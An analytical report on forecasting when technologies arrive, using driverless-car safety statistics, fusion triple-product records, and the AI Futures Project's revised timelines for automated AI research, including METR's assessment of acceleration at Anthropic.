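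Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes far more miles if it is only slightly safer. A car with a 20% lower death rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. With a 5% lower rate, it would have to drive 215 billion. A car that caused 80% fewer deaths would have a good chance of passing the test within 580 million miles, because it would probably cause no more than two deaths in that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate.

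Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace, the company would have passed 275 million in July. Those miles don't complete the test, because they include a death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. This death counts because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The human rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles.

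The standard a technology has to meet also rises. Human drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, a drop of about 2.4% a year, which Kalra and Paddock attribute largely to better car design.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that this arithmetic considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would put a driverless car on the road without earlier evidence that it was safe, and the miles only add to that evidence. But the writer concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the tester's initial confidence. A forecaster should therefore expect a delay between a car becoming safe enough and anyone being able to show it.

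### Fusion and the triple product

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so they join only in an extremely hot gas, called a plasma. Physicists track progress with the *triple product*, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected its values from decades of experiments:

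triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is their temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and τ is the confinement time, a measure of how slowly the plasma loses its heat. One keV is equivalent to about 12 million degrees Celsius. At around 20 keV, a magnetic machine needs a triple product of about 10^21 to release as much fusion energy as it receives in heating.

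The table gives record values for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets. The values come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). The last row is a projection for ITER, an international machine under construction in France, which should release ten times the energy its heating systems deliver.

| Machine | Year | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product | Doubling time since the row above |
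|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 11 months |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |
| JET | 1991 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 3 years |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 9 years |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10^21 | 14 years |

From 1969 to 1995, the fusion triple product rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. ITER's level was only 9.4 times higher than the 1995 level, or 3.2 doublings away. At that pace, someone would have reached it in 2000.

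Much of the early gain came from temperature, which physicists could raise by adding more powerful heating. But higher temperatures help only up to about 30 keV, and TFTR, an American machine, was already well past that, so its record makes the remaining gap look smaller than it was. JET, a European machine in England, had the right temperature in 1991 but still needed 2.4 times the density and 4.6 times the confinement time to reach ITER's level.

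The standard way to lengthen confinement time is to build a bigger machine. Heat leaks out through the edge of the plasma, and if it spreads at the same rate, doubling the radius makes it take about four times as long to escape but also multiplies the volume by eight. ITER's plasma has roughly ten times the volume of JET's, and ITER costs far more than any one country has been willing to pay.

The Soviet Union proposed an international fusion reactor in 1985. The partners signed the ITER agreement to build it in 2006. They began assembly in 2020 and now plan full-power experiments for 2039. Meanwhile, fusion efforts elsewhere shrank. Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third for 1996, and the American test reactor TFTR closed in 1997.

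TFTR's 1995 record still stood in Wurzel and Hsu's August 2025 compilation. The first machine they list that should beat it is SPARC, in 2027 at the earliest. SPARC belongs to an American company and has a projected triple product of about 6 × 10^21. It uses much stronger magnets to hold a denser plasma, so it can be far smaller than ITER. If SPARC works, the delay will have ended without the need for a very large machine.

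The flat record also makes the field look more stagnant than it was. JET ran fusion experiments again in 2021 and 2023 and released more energy in a single run than any machine before it. But its operators were preparing for ITER and weren't trying to raise the triple product.

Laser fusion closed the gap to scientific breakeven in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California released 1.5 times as much energy as its lasers delivered to the fuel. In April 2025 it reached 4.13 times. The gap to a power station is still wide, because the lasers use roughly 150 times as much energy in electricity as they deliver in light, so even the best shot returned less than 3% of that electricity. The triple product is no longer a useful measure of progress here, because fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which lowers the triple product even as the energy released goes up.

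### What an observer could have seen

The slowdown in fusion was visible in the published records, where the doubling time had lengthened from 11 months to three years by 1991. Here the short recent record was a better guide than the long one, although Farmer and Lafond's cost data suggest keeping a long record and distrusting a short recent one. Extrapolating the pace from 1984 to 1995, a doubling every four years, gives 2008 for reaching ITER's level instead of 2000.

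Even 2008 was much too early, as forecasters could have seen from building plans. In 1995 nobody was constructing a large enough tokamak. JET had taken five years to build and another 14 to reach its best energy gain, in 1997. A larger machine begun in 1995 on the same schedule would have reached its best gain in 2014. When progress depends on a few very large machines, the gap can't close before the construction schedule allows, whatever date the trend line gives. The schedule also distinguishes a pause from the top of an S-curve, since a record can stay flat because the next machine isn't ready.

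Loss of effort is hard to predict, though easy to see once it happens. One solution is to make the forecast depend on spending, since a trend may need growing effort, as Moore's law did. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration projected when a demonstration fusion reactor would be ready under each of several budgets. The date was about 1990 with the largest budget and never with the smallest. Actual spending later fell below the smallest budget, so the 1990 forecast was never tested, though people who remember only the date think it failed.

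The growth of the requirement was harder to foresee. John Lawson, who worked out the conditions for fusion in 1955, thought an energy gain of 2 would make a useful reactor. ITER's designers aim for 10 and don't expect even that machine to generate electricity. With self-driving cars, the death rate for human drivers was public from the start, but nobody had a list of everything a car would have to cope with. Lee pointed out one item in 2010: drivers read pedestrians' body language to know whether it is safe to go.

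Developers can estimate how much of such a list is missing. A method I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, counts the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. If 40 of the first 100 failures were each the only one of their kind, about 40% of the next failures will be of kinds nobody has seen. A high share means much of the work remains, even if the car rarely fails. But the method needs a detailed log of failures, which companies rarely publish.

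Outsiders could roughly track progress because California made companies report how often a human tester had to take over from the software. Waymo's average rose from about 5,000 miles between takeovers in 2016 to about 30,000 in 2020, doubling roughly every 19 months. The figures are crude because companies had some freedom in what they counted and where they drove, but outsiders could still tell from them that progress was several times slower than in the desert races.

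Company withdrawals were a worse guide. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in 2024. They gave up after the work took longer than planned, so their departure was mostly a result of the delay. Concluding from it that the technology had stalled would have been badly wrong about Waymo, which drove about as far in the second quarter of 2026 as the insurers' study had recorded for all of 2021 to 2024.

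## How have forecasts of automated AI research used gaps and rates?

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. The first supported AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and far surpasses people during 2027. The group moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. It published many of its inputs, so outsiders can often tell whether a new date came from a change in the improvement rate, the requirement or the model.

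### Extending the time-horizon trend

In the timelines forecast for AI 2027, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic asked when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. They defined this as a system that the company could run with 5% of its computing power, at 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

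One of their two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Jurkovic estimated that a horizon of 1.5 months of work was required. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised his estimate to ten years on METR's scale to allow for the limits of METR's tasks and timings.

Both forecasters put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 10% to a slowdown, and 45% to acceleration, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what their central figures imply, with a year counted as 2,000 working hours.

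| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Gap from 15 minutes | 16.3 doublings | 10 doublings |
| Time with steady doubling | 73 months | 45 months |
| Time if each doubling is 10% faster | 37 months | 29 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That costs 28 months with steady doubling but only eight months on the accelerating path.

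The forecasters then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does. They also assumed that AI would speed up research in the meantime. The median in both forecasters' simulations was 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

### Benchmarks and gaps

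The forecasters' other method started from RE-Bench, a test of research engineering tasks. In early 2025 the best AI score was about 0.6, close to the 0.66 that a typical expert reached in eight hours. They called the test saturated at 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best people. They fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

Real research is harder than the test, so they listed the differences and estimated how many months each would take to overcome at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

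| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
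| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

If progress continued at a constant pace from mid-2026, Lifland's gaps would close at about the start of 2030. With the assumed help from AI, his median for this method was 2028, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Estimating each gap separately makes such disagreements easy to trace. For example, FutureSearch allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, while Jurkovic allowed three months.

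The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside both models, such as politics and the economy. Lifland's final median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. All three were later than 2027, which was one of the most likely single years in the models.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the forecast and its code, objecting mainly to the accelerating curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, so it passes every possible requirement by December 2028.

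A Reddit user showed how little the gap matters on the accelerating curve by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at 4.5 months each but take eight months on that curve. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

Lifland gave this curve only a 45% probability, but that is enough to limit how late the forecast can be. He was 90% confident that the current doubling time was nine months or less, and at nine months the curve reaches infinity in September 2032. The accelerating runs alone therefore give about a 40% chance of reaching the required horizon by then, however long that horizon is.

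The critic also objected that the forecasters had used fixed values instead of ranges for two inputs. One was the 15-minute starting horizon, although METR's estimates have wide error bars. The other was the 10% reduction in doubling time from one doubling to the next, which affects the result far more.

The forecasters expected acceleration partly because METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024, but the critic pointed out that this could also be a switch to a faster steady rate. The forecasters also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Their rule makes the later step take about 63% as long as the earlier one. The critic doubted that the later step would be easier, because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

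A third argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. The critic showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a company released two models 24 months apart, but had finished the first seven months before its release and the second only one month before. It finished the models 30 months apart, so the release dates make progress look faster than it was.

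Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with the critic about method but accepted some points and agreed to drop the argument about release dates. He had already revised the forecast in May in response to other feedback, moving his median to 2029 for the time-horizon method and 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. A later version also gave a range for the 10% figure.

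In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in how they estimated AI's effect on the speed of research on the way to a superhuman coder. They had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. If research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed now and 8.5 times at the end, the halfway figure should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

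### Gaps that nobody has listed

A list of gaps can include only differences people have noticed. When AI closes those, people may notice others, as happened with driverless cars. The forecasters allowed for this with the "anything else" row, but it makes up only 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's, and they had no record to base it on.

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who had joined the group's forecasting work, suggested a possible new gap. He suggested that the last obstacle to automated coding might be getting AI systems to reason soundly and do what their developers want. He thought that if those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, progress could slow once they become the limit. He lowered the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown obstacles.

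The objection is weaker if one improvement closes several gaps together. The forecasters expected this to some extent, which is why they allowed so little time for AI to learn to handle several projects at once.

### What changed in each revision

| Forecast | Milestone | Medians | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030, Jurkovic 2028 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Model |
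| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Rate, and Kokotajlo's requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Scales |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 likely, according to all of them | Rate |

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. This is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so comparing the new dates directly with the old ones understates how much later the new forecast is. The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. The group used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated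 coder would need. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecast's inputs in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because METR had published a faster trend and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also reduced the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

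The effect of each change is easy to calculate at a constant rate. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour.

| Doubling time | Three-year requirement | One-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4.5 months | 56 months | 49 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

For Kokotajlo, the faster rate alone cuts 19 months from the forecast, and the lower requirement alone cuts nine. Together they cut 25 months, slightly less than the sum, because the doublings he no longer needs would have taken less time at the faster rate. Lifland's new rate alone cuts about 12 months for the same gap. In the full model, which has other inputs and lets the rate change, both medians became about a year and a half earlier.

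By August the group was less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate, which could change the forecast date enormously. The group added two other scales, the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

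An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

The exact requirement matters less on this scale. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Present uplift is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR experiment had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029.

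Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three scales, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same person guessed the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that it might have been biased towards its existing views.

### Grading the scenario

The group also compares events with its own scenario, AI 2027. A measure that has made half the progress predicted in the scenario by a given date has a pace of 50%. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace of the 2025 predictions at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75%.

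The average covers very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rose to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the April 2025 model, but grew at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph the group had shared, which contained an error.

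In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the average consisted mostly of measures such as test scores and data centres. AI's contribution to research speed, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the prediction. The group pointed out in reply that revenue, a measure of real usefulness, had since passed the predicted level. Both points are fair, but research speed matters more to the date, and nobody outside the companies could measure it well.

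### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied this question inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

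METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A gap that would take two years to close at the old pace would take 12 months at twice that pace, 18 months at 1.3 times and eight months at three times.

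Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that their own work had become about 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

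Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR had access that no other outside group has had, so its judgment deserves weight, but its 80% figure is still a guess based on mostly secret evidence.

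Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training the final model, and METR's confident statement covered only training. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. If researcher productivity and compute both rise 2.5-fold, software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast, but compute accounts for 45% of the increase, measured in logarithms. Tadepalli's full calculation puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He infers the growth in research compute partly from Anthropic's incentives, so his result is a plausible alternative rather than a correction. The split matters for forecasts because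 a company has to pay for extra compute, whereas AI's contribution may grow as the models improve.

### When progress speeds up progress

The basic formula divides the gap by a constant rate. If AI helps to develop better AI, the rate depends on how much of the gap AI has already closed. Let x be progress since today, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and let s(x) be the current pace as a multiple of the old one. Then

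dx/dt = s(x)

and a gap of size G closes after

time = ∫₀ᴳ dx / s(x)

With s fixed at 1, this is the old formula. The table takes a gap of four years at the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 4 years |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 2 years |
| Starts at twice, doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 1.1 years |
| Starts at twice, halves with every two years' worth of progress | 4.3 years |

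Today's pace is the same in the last three rows, so measuring it can't distinguish between them. Progress accelerates if each advance speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. It slows if the added difficulty outweighs the speedup, as it did in the research fields where Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity. The growth in the accelerating row can't continue forever, since it would reach infinite progress in about 17 months.

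Even keeping AI progress at twice its old pace requires more and more help from AI, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times after several months because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner.

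That is close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported, though Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calls her figure very uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speedup very unlikely. The staff reports may therefore have been more accurate than sceptics thought. But if Tadepalli is right about research compute, AI needn't have sped up the researchers nearly as much.

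A forecaster also has to avoid counting AI's help twice. If AI is already speeding up research, the latest trend includes that speedup, and adding it again makes the forecast date too early. The group's model made this mistake by assuming that people were producing the current rate without AI, and the group corrected it in August 2026.

### The November forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a figure of about 1.7 for how much AI had sped up progress. This is 2^0.8, the speedup if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, measured in logarithms. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November 2026. By this measure, progress was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it had been far behind in February. Ryan Greenblatt of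 Redwood Research had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The group's new milestone was the *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

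Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by extending several recent trends. Progress in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. The uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. None of these extrapolations includes a further speedup from automation, so the early dates depend mainly on the recent rate continuing.

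They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because a slower rise to 1.7 was less common in the full set of runs.

Selecting runs this way treats 1.7 as known, but METR's estimate is uncertain, and a result that seemed very unlikely beforehand needs stronger evidence than an expected one. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a speedup of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, a 4% chance would rise to only 29%. Someone who trusted the August model less and started from 20% would end at 71%. The size of the revision therefore depends as much on how far the group should have trusted its old model as on the study.

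### Reasons to expect later dates

METR's index covers tasks that a program can easily check. Progress may be slower on research that calls for judgment, and Naam's comparison with company records suggests that real work lags behind the tests. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

A single jump may explain part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, replots METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic built Mythos, a larger type of model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump has already happened, so only the growth rate affects the remaining wait. A gap that would take two years to close at the earlier rate would take 15 months at 1.63 times that rate and 13 months at METR's 1.9 times, so this reading delays the date by only two months.

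The delay would be larger if the current rate depends on a temporary source of growth. Developers have been putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They can increase this compute much faster than their total compute while it is a small share of the total, but only about as fast as the total once the share is large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's study found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026 and no clear sign of one in the next 12 months, but METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

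The November dates also depend on nobody choosing to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI developers to do so. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. The group itself wants an industry-wide pause. If one happens, automated research could arrive years after 2027 even if the group is right about how fast the technology could improve.

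## How accurate are such forecasts, and which practices improve them?

Nobody can check the November forecasts of automated research before 2027, but many older forecasts can already be checked. People who predict the year a new technology will arrive are often wrong by several years, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 have more often been too low than too high, although some of the same forecasters expected too much of other technologies.

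### Whether and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded old forecasts that gave a year for an event. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so an event predicted for ten years ahead had to happen between year 7 and year 13. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did.

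The 38% success rate is better than it looks. The earlier forecast, with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval from 5 to 20, gives only a 43% chance that the event falls between years 7 and 13, so even a forecaster who judged the uncertainty perfectly and named the median year would fail this test more often than not. The 14% rate for long forecasts suggests a real weakness, because the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast. If forecasting errors grew only in proportion to that length, long forecasts should pass as often as short ones.

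Fye and colleagues found that predicted events came late about as often as early. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but events predicted from expert opinion were the most likely to happen at all.

Kott and Perconti's study mostly tested whether predicted technologies arrived, not when. They took 81 predictions about the ground warfare technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each had come true. A prediction earned full marks if a working, tested system existed anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

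This is consistent with the 14%, because a prediction got full marks whether the technology arrived just before the deadline or twenty years earlier. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions too vague to check and technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee.

Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) found a similar difference among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright suggests that forecasts about computing did better because the field already had steady trends to extend in 1967.

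### The record on AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to reach about 50% in 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked about MATH again in a tournament that year. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. By the time the institute graded the first results, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

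| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would make all four. The participants were, however, too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

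Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also showed no sign of beating the rule.

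*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

A set of forecasts can look accurate on average because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2016, AI researchers estimated dates for 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged those estimates "just right" overall, but progress had been slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language.

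Forecasts of test scores for 2025 were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Most had worked in AI for only a few years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
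| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

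Some respondents had an advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score to about 25%. Even so, a group that expected unusually fast AI progress underestimated revenue by almost half. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Depending on the test, 70 to 87% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

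### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, when the best 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Within weeks, AI had covered more than a third of the distance to her forecast in hours, or slightly more than half in doublings.

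METR's estimate for that model had a very wide margin of error, so by itself it was a weak reason to revise the forecast. Cotra also considered that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. She raised her forecast to over 100 hours but doubted that METR could measure it. By May METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not use its test to check either of her forecasts properly.

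The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked them about the 80% horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

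A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the experts' median forecast. That forecast, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, implies a doubling every 216 days, which is slower than either of METR's trends. METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days would have given about 3.7 hours, and its recent one of 131 days about 5.8.

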